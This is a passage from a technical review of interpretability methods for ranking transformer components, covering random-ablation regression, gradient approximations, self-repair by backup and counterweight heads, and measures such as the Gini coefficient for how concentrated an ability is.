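A third approach removes many components at once, at random, and works out afterwards which ones were responsible for the damage. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, call their version COAR. It removes a random 5% or 10% of the components in each run and fits a linear model to the scores:

$$f(C') \approx b + \sum_{i \notin C'} w_i$$

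Here $C'$ is the set of removed components, $f(C')$ is the model's score without them, and $w_i$ is the estimated contribution of component $i$. Ordinary least squares finds the weights $w_i$ and the constant $b$ that best fit all the runs. Each component is removed along with many different sets of others, so its weight is an average effect across models that are also missing other components, whereas a sweep measures the effect of removing it from an otherwise intact model.

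Shah and colleagues tested COAR mainly on image classifiers. They removed new random sets of components and compared the model's actual scores with the predictions. In a ResNet-50, which they divided into 22,720 components, COAR's predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the actual scores, compared with 0.34 for predictions made by adding up the individual effects from a sweep. In a vision transformer, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.65. The test favors COAR, which was fitted to joint removals of the same size, but the results show that individual effects can be a poor guide to what happens when many components are missing.

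COAR doesn't reduce the number of runs. Shah and colleagues used 100,000 runs for the ResNet-50, more than four per component. Least squares needs at least as many runs as there are unknown weights, so a researcher who wants to use fewer has to assume something about the weights.

Bair and colleagues assume that only a few heads matter for a task (sparsity) and that the effect of removing several of these heads is roughly the sum of their individual effects (additivity). These assumptions let them use compressed sensing, a signal-processing technique for recovering a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are zero. In theory, the number of runs needed to find $k$ important heads among $N$ then grows in proportion to $k \log(N/k)$ instead of $N$. With five important heads out of 1,024, $k \log(N/k)$ is about 27, and the number of runs is that value times an unknown constant.

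Their method records which heads were missing in each of $M$ runs in a table $\Phi$, with $\Phi_{ij} = 1$ if run $i$ removed head $j$ and 0 otherwise. The scores form a list $y$. A Lasso regression then estimates the change $x_j$ that each head's removal causes:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x \; \frac{1}{2M}\lVert y - (\beta_0 + \Phi x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert x \rVert_1$$

The squared term penalises a poor fit to the scores, and $\beta_0$ is the score with nothing removed. The last term penalises the sum of the estimates' absolute values, which pushes most estimates to exactly zero. Removing the heads with the most negative estimates lowers the score most.

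For GSM8K, Bair and colleagues used 100 runs, each removing 2% of the heads (about 20). In their preferred "stratified" version, they balanced the sets so that each head was missing equally often, about twice. If removing a head lowers the score by 30 points, both runs without it score about 30 points too low, and in roughly 70% of cases it is the only head missing from both, so it is easy to identify. A head that lowers the score by 2 points is much harder to find. With 100 problems, one changed answer moves the score by a full point. Removing just five random heads lowered the GSM8K score by 6.0 points on average, with a standard deviation of 5.8, so the other 19 heads in the set can easily hide a 2-point effect.

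To compare the methods, Bair and colleagues removed each method's top five heads and measured the loss on GSM8K, short programming problems (MBPP), requests for swear words, and rhyming. The table gives the losses for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, with the number of runs in brackets.

| Method | GSM8K | MBPP | Swearing | Rhyming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 55.4 (5,120) | 20.0 (5,120) | 87.5 (5,120) | 59.3 (5,120) |
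| Single sweep | 47.9 (1,024) | 17.0 (1,024) | 59.9 (1,024) | 43.4 (1,024) |
| Lasso, unbalanced sets | 39.5 (200) | 9.4 (200) | 85.4 (400) | 28.3 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced sets | 48.4 (100) | 16.0 (200) | 85.4 (200) | 34.5 (100) |
| Lasso, balanced sets, mean of three seeds | 40.6 (100) | 11.7 (200) | 80.0 (200) | 18.3 (100) |

Greedy search did the most damage on every task. With balanced sets, the Lasso matched the single sweep on GSM8K with a tenth of the runs and did much better on swearing. But on all four tasks, the Lasso figure in this comparison is better than its average over three random seeds. On average, it did less damage than the sweep on every task except swearing. More runs helped, and with 300 the average loss on GSM8K rose to 52.4 points. Another comparison in the same paper gives only 41.1 points for 300 runs, so results probably vary more between repetitions than the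 three seeds suggest.

The run counts also leave out the search for good settings. Bair and colleagues recommend starting with 100, 200 and 300 runs, each with 1%, 2% and 5% of the heads removed. Trying all nine combinations takes 1,800 runs, more than a full sweep of the model. The method therefore saves runs only if settings carry over from one task or model to another, and the settings they chose differed across tasks and models. For swearing, 6 of the 12 test prompts had already been used to select the heads, so that result is only partly held-out.

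Bair and colleagues calculated the method's recall on GSM8K to see whether it finds the same heads as a sweep. With 100 runs, it found on average 50% of the sweep's top two heads, 33% of its top five and 20% of its top ten. With 300 runs, the figures were 67%, 53% and 27%. They explain that only two heads matter much for GSM8K, since removing just those two lowers the score by 35 points, and that the order of the rest is mostly noise. This is a reasonable explanation for the low recall of the top five and ten, but not of the top two, since the method missed one of those two heads on average with 100 runs.

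These results support using the method to quickly find some of the heads a task needs, but not to count them. The penalty $\lambda$ sets small effects to zero, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter list. Because the method assumes the answer is sparse, it can't test whether that is true. Bair and colleagues fix the number of heads at five in advance instead of inferring it from the regression. Finding how many components account for 80% of the total effect requires measuring every component, as a sweep does.

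A study can also relax the assumption of additivity. ProxySPEX, another regression method, also estimates interactions between heads. In a test by Bair and colleagues, ablating the top five heads it found after 500 runs lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, about the same drop as their own method produced after 300. This is weak evidence that interactions don't matter, because they gave ProxySPEX a tenth of the runs that its developers had used in similar experiments. They also restricted it to the 96 heads of layers 14 to 16, which include both of the important maths heads.

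### Gradient approximations

Attribution patching estimates the effect of every component without removing any of them. A gradient says how fast the score changes when a component's output changes slightly. Multiplying it by the size of the actual change gives an estimate of the effect. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the formula for replacing a component's output on a prompt $x$ with its output on an altered prompt $x'$:

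$$\hat{e}_c = \big(a_c(x') - a_c(x)\big)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

Here $a_c$ is the component's output and $L$ is the score. For zero-ablation, the replacement is 0, and the effect as defined earlier (intact score minus ablated score) becomes

$$E(c) \approx a_c(x)^\top \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_c}$$

A single backward pass gives the gradients for all components at once. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, counts two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Zero-ablation doesn't need the second forward pass, because there is no altered prompt. Using gradients saves even more computation for edges, the connections between pairs of components, because they far outnumber the components. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that a small constant number of passes replaces one pass per edge.

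The estimate is accurate only if the score changes linearly between the two values, and often it doesn't. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the estimates with real replacements for individual edges and found a weak match ($R^2 = 0.27$). On average, the estimates were about twice as large as the real effects. Yet *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the same method recovers most of the components researchers found by hand in well-studied tasks. So gradient estimates can be accurate enough to identify important components but too inaccurate to measure each one's share of the total effect.

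Zeroing changes a component's output so much that a linear estimate of the effect is especially likely to be wrong. In the earlier example, a component's output $c$ was about 10 and a later neuron computed $\max(0,\, 8 - c)$. The neuron outputs 0 for any $c$ near 10, so the gradient and the estimated effect are both zero. But setting $c$ to 0 raises the neuron's output to 8.

Integrated gradients reduce this error by averaging the gradient over many steps between the two values. In the example, as $c$ moves from 10 to 0, the gradient is 0 for the first fifth and −1 for the rest, an average of −0.8. Multiplying this by the change of −10 gives 8, the correct answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* applied the idea to edges in EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients). EAP-IG moves the input embeddings step by step from one prompt to the other, and each step needs a forward and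 a backward pass.

EAP-IG also works with KL divergence, a popular score on which plain attribution patching fails. KL divergence is at its minimum when nothing has changed, so its gradient there is zero, and plain attribution patching estimates zero effect for every component. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a set of rules for passing credit backwards through a network. It tracks the effects of real replacements more closely than plain gradients do and needs a similar amount of compute.

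### Scores from a single forward pass

Some rankings need neither removals nor gradients. Keng and Sun ranked components by how accurate the model would be if it answered using only one component's direct contribution to the logits. On the definition task, head 1 of layer 31 reached 74.4% by itself, close to the full model's 76.1%, but removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.20 points, no more than removing the most damaging of the ten random components did. Head 24 of layer 17 scored only slightly higher by itself, at 75.5%, but removing it lowered accuracy by 6.49 points, over thirty times as much as removing the first head.

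In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) use the model's weights and the values from one forward pass to calculate how strongly each component influences later ones. For a later attention head, the score is how much the component's output makes the head's attention scores vary across positions. It measures variation because adding the same amount to every position's attention score leaves the attention weights unchanged. For a later MLP layer with input weights $W_{\text{up}}$, the score is the length of the vector $c\,W_{\text{up}}$, where $c$ is the component's output. A component's total influence on later heads is the sum of its scores over all of them, and its total influence on later MLP layers is calculated the same way.

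They tested these totals against removals in five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's total and the rise in prediction loss when it was removed was between 0.72 and 0.96. That is a strong result for a method that needs so little compute, but it has some limits. They removed a component only from the inputs of later attention layers or of later MLP layers, and left its direct contribution to the logits in place. They tested five components per layer, chosen to cover the whole range of scores, which makes a high correlation easier to get. They measured the loss on general text, so the totals predict importance for language modelling as a whole and may not predict importance for a particular task.

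The same method can also trace credit for a single answer back through the model, and this revealed a bias towards early components. Components in layer 0 received high credit on prompts like the one about Mary and John, but they received it just as reliably on similar prompts that removed the task by not repeating a name. Heads that earlier experiments had shown to perform the task lost much of their credit on those prompts. Chen and colleagues conclude that the layer-0 components act like a constant bias. Researchers can discover this only by running matched prompts without the task, and some tasks have no such prompts.

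### A ranking of whole layers

Approximations that save compute matter most when there are many units. When the units are whole layers, a researcher can usually intervene on every one. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) ranks the 72 attention and MLP layers in the 36 blocks of Qwen3-4B, an open model from Alibaba. The task was to choose between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, such as \$20,000 in six months or \$500,000 in ten years.

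They used counterfactual patching on 71 pairs of prompts with stated time horizons. For each layer, they inserted its output from one prompt into the run on the other and measured how much this disrupted the original choice. They also restored the layer's original output in an otherwise altered run and measured how much of the original choice came back. They ranked the layers by the average of the two measurements.

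Attention layer 24 ranked first and was the only layer with a disruption score above 0.5, on a scale where 1 is a complete change of preference. Attention layer 21 and MLP layers 31 and 35 were the rest of the top four. Rios-Sialer and colleagues describe these four as clearly separated from the others, but attention layer 30, in fifth place, had about half the effect of attention layer 24, so stopping at four is partly a matter of judgement. For attention layer 24, disruption exceeded recovery by 0.39, so it was more necessary than sufficient.

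When they ranked single heads and neurons with EAP-IG, using shorter prompts that did not mention time, the same ability looked spread out. No head or neuron had as much as 1% of the total score, and the scores had no gap that would suggest a cutoff. The change of method does not fully explain the difference, because on the prompts with stated horizons, gradient scores for whole layers identified largely the same layers as patching, with attention layer 25 as a conspicuous exception. The change of prompts may have contributed, but scoring heads and neurons instead of layers would make an ability look more spread out in any case, because it divides one layer's effect among dozens of heads or thousands of neurons.

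## How other components compensate for a removed one

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, can each supply the answer to a question, and that the model scores 1 if at least one of them works and 0 otherwise. Removing either head alone leaves the score at 1, because the other still supplies the answer, but removing both drops it to 0. A ranking based on single removals therefore gives A and B each an effect of 0, the same as heads that have nothing to do with the task. If a third head has an effect of 0.02 because its removal slightly disturbs the model, it ranks first.

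Now suppose the model needs both heads, because A finds the right word and B copies it. Removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0, so each head gets credit for the whole effect.

| | Effect of A | Effect of B | Sum | Effect of removing both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The model needs both heads | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Individual effects therefore need not add up to the effect of joint removal, and the sum can be too low or too high. The difference is called the interaction:

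$$I(A,B) = E(\{A,B\}) - E(A) - E(B)$$

The interaction is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. A positive interaction can arise because B always does the same work as A, because B becomes active only when A is removed, or because B normally counteracts A and stops when A is removed. Researchers disagree about how often each happens.

### Backup heads

The best-known case is indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, where the model should complete sentences about Mary and John by naming the person who receives something. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced this ability to 26 attention heads. Three of them, the "name movers", attend to the right name and copy it to the output. Two "negative name movers" lower the logit of the name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues replaced the name movers' outputs with averages, other heads, which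 they called "backup name movers", took over the copying.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups matter. The logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name was 2.57 in the intact model and 2.29 without the three name movers. Removing the name movers also raised the direct contribution of the eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects, so this is a real example of the first row of the table.

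### Compensation by later layers

Whole layers compensate too. McGrath and colleagues, whose experiment on a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model found total effects smaller than direct ones, also measured where the difference came from. For each removed layer $m$, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer with and without $m$, and added up the changes:

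$$\mathrm{CE}(m) = \sum_{l \text{ after } m} \big[\mathrm{DE}_{\text{without } m}(l) - \mathrm{DE}_{\text{intact}}(l)\big]$$

Suppose an attention layer adds 3 to the logit. If we zero-ablate it, a later attention layer adds 1.5 instead of 0.5, and a late MLP layer subtracts 1 instead of 2. Each change restores 1 of the lost 3, so the logit falls by only 1.

McGrath and colleagues observed both kinds of response. In their examples, one later attention layer increased its contribution, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers often lower the logit of the leading answer, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, and after a removal they lowered it less. The response came more from attention layers when an early layer was removed and more from MLP layers when a late one was. When they removed attention layer 23 of 32, nearly all of the response came from MLP layers,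 and the removed layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70% of the lost logit.

A toy model by McGrath and colleagues shows why a small total effect can mean either erasure or backup. One component outputs $x$, which normally equals $u$, and a later component adds $f$ to give $y = x + f$. If $f = -x$, the later component erases the earlier one, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ when $x = 0$, the later component is a backup, and $y$ is $u$ either way. Setting $x$ to zero doesn't change $y$ in either case, although only the erasing component is active in the intact model.

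Wang and colleagues suspected that backups came from dropout, which trains a model to work with missing parts. Dropout can't be the general explanation, because the Chinchilla model also has backups and was trained without it.

### Partial and noisy repair

These experiments covered narrow tasks. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked at ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of their models. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text and measured the logit of the correct next token:

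$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

If a head's direct effect on a logit is 0.5 but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. In all seven models plotted, removing many of the heads in later layers led to self-repair on the 2% of tokens where the removed head's direct effect was largest.

On average, the rest of the model restored only part of a removed head's effect, and the amount varied widely. For the same head, it might restore almost nothing on one token and more than the whole loss on another, in which case removing the head improved the prediction. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the direct effect had no clear relation to the loss after removal. A researcher therefore can't correct a ranking by assuming that the model restores a fixed share of every direct effect, such as 70%.

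Some of the repair needs no response from any later head or MLP layer. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number, $S'$ instead of $S$. If nothing else changes, the logit changes by

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}_{\text{head}}$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling restores more than half of the head's contribution.

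Zero-ablation is especially prone to this. For one head in Pythia-160M, which Rushing and Nanda chose as a clear example, $S/S'$ was above 1 on 100% of the tokens they examined under zero-ablation, 99% under mean-ablation and 91% under resampling. Zeroing another head in the last block sometimes raised the correct token's logit even where that head's direct effect was positive.

Rushing and Nanda estimate normalisation's contribution at around 30%. In their summary they describe this as a share of self-repair, but they calculate it by dividing by the head's direct effect and capping the result for each token between 0 and 100%. They treat the figure as a sign that normalisation matters, not as a precise estimate.

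They also traced erasure to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, they removed one late head and looked at the 11,008 neurons of the last MLP layer. On more than 40% of the tokens where the head mattered most, a single neuron made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect. Such neurons often lowered the right token's logit in the intact model and lowered it less after the removal. The most important neurons differed between prompts. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, so these few account for only part of the layer's response.

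### Opposition in the intact model

Some layers partly cancel the output of earlier layers even in an intact model, so perhaps much of the apparent repair after an ablation is just the end of that cancellation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, a block's output pointed partly against the previous block's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 would be exactly opposite). When they strengthened a block's contribution to the next block's input, the next block opposed it more, roughly in proportion. When they removed the contribution, some blocks, mostly early ones, switched to supporting it. However, they did not find this pattern in GPT-2, so it can't explain that model's backup name movers.

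Ahmad and colleagues make a stronger claim. They argue that a later component often responds to an earlier one by a fixed rule that holds with or without ablation:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

On Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale, $\lambda$ is 1 when the earlier component's signal is intact, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. The later component's contribution to the right answer is $E_r = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$, where $\text{own}_r$ is the part that doesn't depend on the earlier component and $\gamma_r$ is the slope. Suppose $\text{own}_r$ is 0.1 and $\gamma_r$ is −0.3. The contribution is then −0.2 in the intact model, +0.1 at the neutral dose and +0.4 at the reversed one. In an ablation study, the component would appear to change from harmful to helpful, although it followed the same rule throughout. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with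 a negative slope a counterweight.

Testing this claim takes a series of doses rather than a single ablation, because a counterweight's contribution should change steadily with the dose, whereas that of a backup that switches on should stay flat until the signal is weak enough and then rise. Ahmad and colleagues first tested 81 neurons and similar small units in the four models that judged statements true or false. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well ($R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model).

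This is good evidence that most of these units do not switch suddenly. It is weaker evidence that their response is linear, because a curve fitted to the same three doses predicted the other doses better, as Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. Rushing and Nanda's much higher estimate doesn't contradict this, because removing a signal shrinks the residual stream, while reversing it does not necessarily do so.

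Ahmad and colleagues then tested the indirect-object task by shifting the outputs of two name movers, heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, step by step towards their outputs on the same sentence with the names exchanged. Ten heads of the published circuit come late enough in the model to respond. Seven followed the straight-line rule, and all were counterweights. Two had slopes too small to distinguish from zero. The tenth, a negative name mover, had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also shifted the other negative name mover, head 7 of layer 10.

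Head 7 of layer 10 had the steepest slope, at −0.886, seven times the next largest. This head suppresses names that the model is about to predict. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces the suppression to the name movers' output. When that output was replaced with output from a sentence about other names, the head attended almost equally to the right and wrong names. Removing the name movers therefore leaves the head with less to suppress, and the weaker suppression looks like repair.

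### What remains of backup heads

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measured the effects of the same heads with and without the three name movers. They replaced outputs with those from a sentence containing three unrelated names. The table shows the changes they found alongside the slopes from the dose test. Heads are labeled by layer and head number.

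| Head | Role | Slope in the dose test | Change in effect without the name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | +1.52 |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | +0.60 |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | +0.07 |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.02 at most, in either direction |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 (not distinguishable from 0) | +0.10 |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 (not distinguishable from 0) | 0.02 at most, in either direction |

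Heads 10.7 and 11.2 fit the counterweight account well. Both reduce performance on the task in the intact model, with effects of −1.25 and −0.36, and improve it when the name movers are removed. Heads 10.10 and 10.1 have about the same effect with or without the name movers, so "backup" is a poor name for them.

Head 10.2 looks more like a true backup, because its effect rises from 0.05 to 0.31. But a counterweight can have an effect near zero in the intact model too, if its own contribution cancels its opposition. Removing the name movers should take the dose from 1 to about 0, so the straight-line rule predicts a rise roughly equal to the slope, which is 0.08 for head 10.2 and 0.13 for head 11.2. The measured rises are three to five times as large. This comparison is rough, since the two studies replaced different sets of name movers and measured effects differently, but it suggests that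 the rule misses part of the response. Head 10.6 may be the best candidate for a head that switches on, because it hardly responded to the doses but became more important after the removal.

The dose test could also have missed real backups, because every dose mixes outputs from two sentences and the name movers copy a name in both. A head that starts working only when no name has been copied might not respond to any such mixture. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some heads work this way, with the earliest of several capable heads doing a job and the later ones staying inactive because it is already done. In support, they report that the backup heads start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components that are idle until an ablation.

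Later components compensate for removed ones, but they were often already active before the removal. In the indirect-object task, the largest response comes from a head that was already working against the name movers. Ranking components by the effect of removing each one alone misses both idle backups, whose removal changes nothing, and opposing components, whose removal improves performance.

### Joint removal and searching for backups

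The most direct remedy is to remove a group of components together and compare the damage with the sum of their individual effects. If the damage is much greater, the group contains redundancy. But removing more components doesn't always do more damage. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the indirect-object circuit lowered the score by 4.75, while replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, but push the model toward the wrong name once the circuit's outputs are replaced.

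Removing components jointly requires knowing which ones to group, and GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads alone. Gong and colleagues narrow the search by first removing a known set of heads, such as the name movers. They then measure how much removing each remaining head changes the model's output, and subtract the change from removing the same head in the intact model. The heads whose effect grew most are the likely backups. This method takes about two runs per head.

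In GPT-2 small, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. In a control that first removed other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at a similar depth, the figure fell to about 40%, so the result depends on removing the right heads. The evidence from other mechanisms is weaker. The method's ranking agreed at least slightly with a separate measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

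### Freezing later components

Freezing provides that separate measure. It holds a later component at its output from the intact run while the first component is missing. If the score then falls further, the frozen component had been compensating for part of the loss. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the eight backups, the score fell by another 0.57, so the backups' response matters. The test can't show whether the backups switched on or stopped opposing the name movers, because freezing prevents both.

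Freezing all later components removes self-repair, but it leaves only the direct effect, so it misses early heads that later ones depend on. A milder option is to freeze only the normalisation factors. When Gong and colleagues did this, the success rate of their search rose from 94% to 98%, which suggests that rescaling had been adding noise. Freezing these factors is a useful second measurement in a zero-ablation study, since zeroing tends to change them most.

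### Interaction terms and Shapley values

Another approach is to measure the interactions themselves. For a set $C$ of components, the joint effect is the sum of the individual effects plus an interaction for every pair, every triple and so on:

$$E(C) = \sum_{i \in C} E(i) + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq C} I(i,j) + \dots$$

Measuring every term would require removing every possible subset, so researchers usually measure only selected pairs or groups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found negative interactions in all 36 pairs that combine a head that detects the repeated name with one that uses this information to direct the name movers. These heads work in series, like the two heads in the second row of the opening table.

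They also describe a test that needs no pairs. It compares the loss from corrupting one head in an otherwise intact run with the gain from restoring that head in an otherwise corrupted run. For name mover head 9.9, the loss was 0.29 and the gain was 2.58, which shows that other heads can perform much of its function. Heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern, because restoring one has little effect while the heads that depend on it are still corrupted. The test requires a suitable corrupted version of each prompt.

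Shapley values divide the joint effect among the components. Imagine removing all $n$ components one at a time in a random order, and recording how much further the score falls at each removal. A component's Shapley value is its average fall over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \not\ni i} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[E(C \cup \{i\}) - E(C)\big]$$

If either of two heads is enough, the second removal does all the damage, whereas if both are necessary, the first does. Each head is removed first in one order and second in the other, so its average effect over the two orders is ½ in both cases, and the two averages add up to the joint effect of 1. They are therefore better for counting than the effects of removing each head alone, which sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, but they don't show which case applies.

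The exact calculation requires testing every subset of components, so researchers sample subsets instead. Gong and colleagues mention Neuron Shapley, a 2020 method that averages a component's effect over many sets. Removing the 144 heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, in 100 random orders, would take 14,400 runs. Most of those runs would measure a head's effect in a model that has already lost many other heads, which may have little bearing on what the head does in the intact model.

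### Self-repair and model size

No study appears to have measured whether self-repair grows or shrinks with model size. Rushing and Nanda, who came closest, found repair in models ranging from GPT-2 small to Llama-7B, but they report no trend, and their seven models come from three families that differ in more than size. Patrawala and colleagues say that neighbouring blocks oppose each other at different model sizes, but they do not report how the strength of this opposition changes.

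Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide indirect evidence that interactions between heads can matter more in larger models. They ranked heads by the loss from corrupting them and again by the gain from restoring them. The rank correlation for identifying indirect objects was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. For a task that requires a later year than the one in the prompt, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. But both redundant heads and heads that work in series lower the correlation, so these figures don't measure self-repair.

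Without such a measurement, researchers comparing models of different sizes can't assume that removing a single component understates its importance equally in every model. The Pythia models would suit a direct test because they share training data and differ mainly in size. Rushing and Nanda have already applied their measure to three of them.

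## Turning a ranking into a number

After measuring every component's effect, a researcher can summarise the effects in one number and compare it between models. Researchers use several such numbers, and the choice can change which of two models counts as more concentrated, even when every effect is measured perfectly.

### The cumulative share curve

Sort the components so that $E_1$ is the largest effect and $E_N$ the smallest. The cumulative share of the first $k$ components is

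$$C(k) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} E_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} E_i}$$

If no effect is negative, this curve climbs from 0 to 1, and it climbs steeply at first if a few components have most of the effect. The component count to 80% is the point where it reaches 0.8, and the component share divides that count by the number of components:

$$K_{80} = \min\{k : C(k) \ge 0.8\}, \qquad s_{80} = \frac{K_{80}}{N}$$

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, report both for models of several sizes. They call the share a "concentration ratio", a confusing name because a lower ratio means a more concentrated profile.

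Suppose Model A has 8 components with effects of 10, 6, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Model B has 16, with effects of 9, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1, followed by nine zeros. The effects add up to 20 in both models, so the count stops when the running total reaches 16, which is 80% of the total. Model A needs two components to reach it (10 + 6) and Model B needs three (9 + 5 + 2). B is therefore more distributed by count but more concentrated by share, since three of 16 is 19% and two of 8 is 25%.

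### The effective number and the Gini coefficient

The count ignores how the effect is divided among the components it includes. Effects of 15, 2, 1, 1 and 1 give a count of two, and so do effects of 8, 8, 2, 1 and 1, although one component dominates the first list and two equal ones dominate the second. The effective number of components distinguishes them:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i E_i\right)^2}{\sum_i E_i^2}$$

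If $n$ components have equal effects and the rest have none, $N_{\text{eff}}$ is exactly $n$. $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.7 for the first list and 3.0 for the second. It is 400/142, or 2.8, for Model A and 400/114, or 3.5, for Model B.

Squaring gives the largest effects most of the weight, so the effective number can miss a long tail of small ones. If one component has an effect of 50 and fifty others have an effect of 1 each, the effective number is 3.9, but the count to 80% is 31. A large gap between the two suggests that many small effects add up to a substantial total.

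*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) applies the effective number, under the name "participation ratio", to the connections between components. After ordinary fine-tuning on a task, the ratio fell to 0.76 of its earlier value in 23 of 32 combinations of task and model. The smallest set of connections that a standard search found sufficient for the task shrank by about half. Both changes suggest concentration, but neither figure can be converted into the other.

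The Gini coefficient comes from economics, where it measures inequality of wealth. With the effects sorted from largest to smallest, it is

$$G = 1 - \frac{2}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{E_i}{\sum_j E_j}\left(i - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The Gini coefficient equals 0 if all effects are the same and $1 - 1/N$ if one component has the whole effect. It is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal on a graph of the cumulative share against the fraction of components included. Model A has a Gini coefficient of 0.66 and Model B has one of 0.77, so B is more concentrated by this measure as well as by the share.

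A Gini coefficient in a paper about attention may measure something else. For example, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same formula to the attention weights inside each head. A high value there means that the head attends to a few places, but it does not tell us how many heads a task needs.

### Count or share

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures of concentration against six criteria, most borrowed from the study of wealth. Two criteria explain why the measures disagree about Models A and B. Under "Cloning", adding an identical copy of the whole population should leave the measure unchanged. Under "Babies", adding members who own nothing should increase the measured concentration. The table applies both changes to Model A.

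| Measure | Model A | Model B | A with every component duplicated | A with eight idle components added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component count to 80% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Component share | 25% | 19% | 25% | 12.5% |
| Effective number | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

Duplicating every component doubles the count and the effective number, while adding idle components changes neither. The share and the Gini coefficient stay the same under duplication but change when idle components are added. The count is more useful for someone who has to inspect the components by hand, since idle components add no work. The share is more useful for finding out whether a larger model spreads an ability over a larger fraction of its components.

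Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria. That doesn't make it the right choice here, because the criteria require a distribution to count as more concentrated when idle members are added, which is the point in dispute. Hurley and Rickard accept that one of the criteria, Cloning, is arguable for some applications.

Real models show the same conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that 85.0% of attention heads take part in the circuits it found in Pythia-70m, and 44.2% in Pythia-1.4b. The smaller model has 48 heads and the larger has 384, so the number taking part rises from about 41 to about 170 while the share nearly halves. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) divides the number of selected components by the total to make models of different sizes comparable. This puts them on one scale, but the share alone doesn't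 show that the larger Pythia model uses about four times as many heads.

Small models also can't reach the most concentrated values. With 4 components, the lowest possible share is 25% and the highest possible Gini coefficient is 0.75. With 96, the limits are about 1% and 0.99. An ability that depends on a single component in both models would therefore look far more concentrated in the larger one by either measure.

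All four measures can change if we add a constant to every effect, though multiplying every effect by a constant leaves them the same. In the earlier example, zeroing added 4 to each of the effects 8, 1 and 1, which lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.47 to 0.21.

### Choosing the threshold

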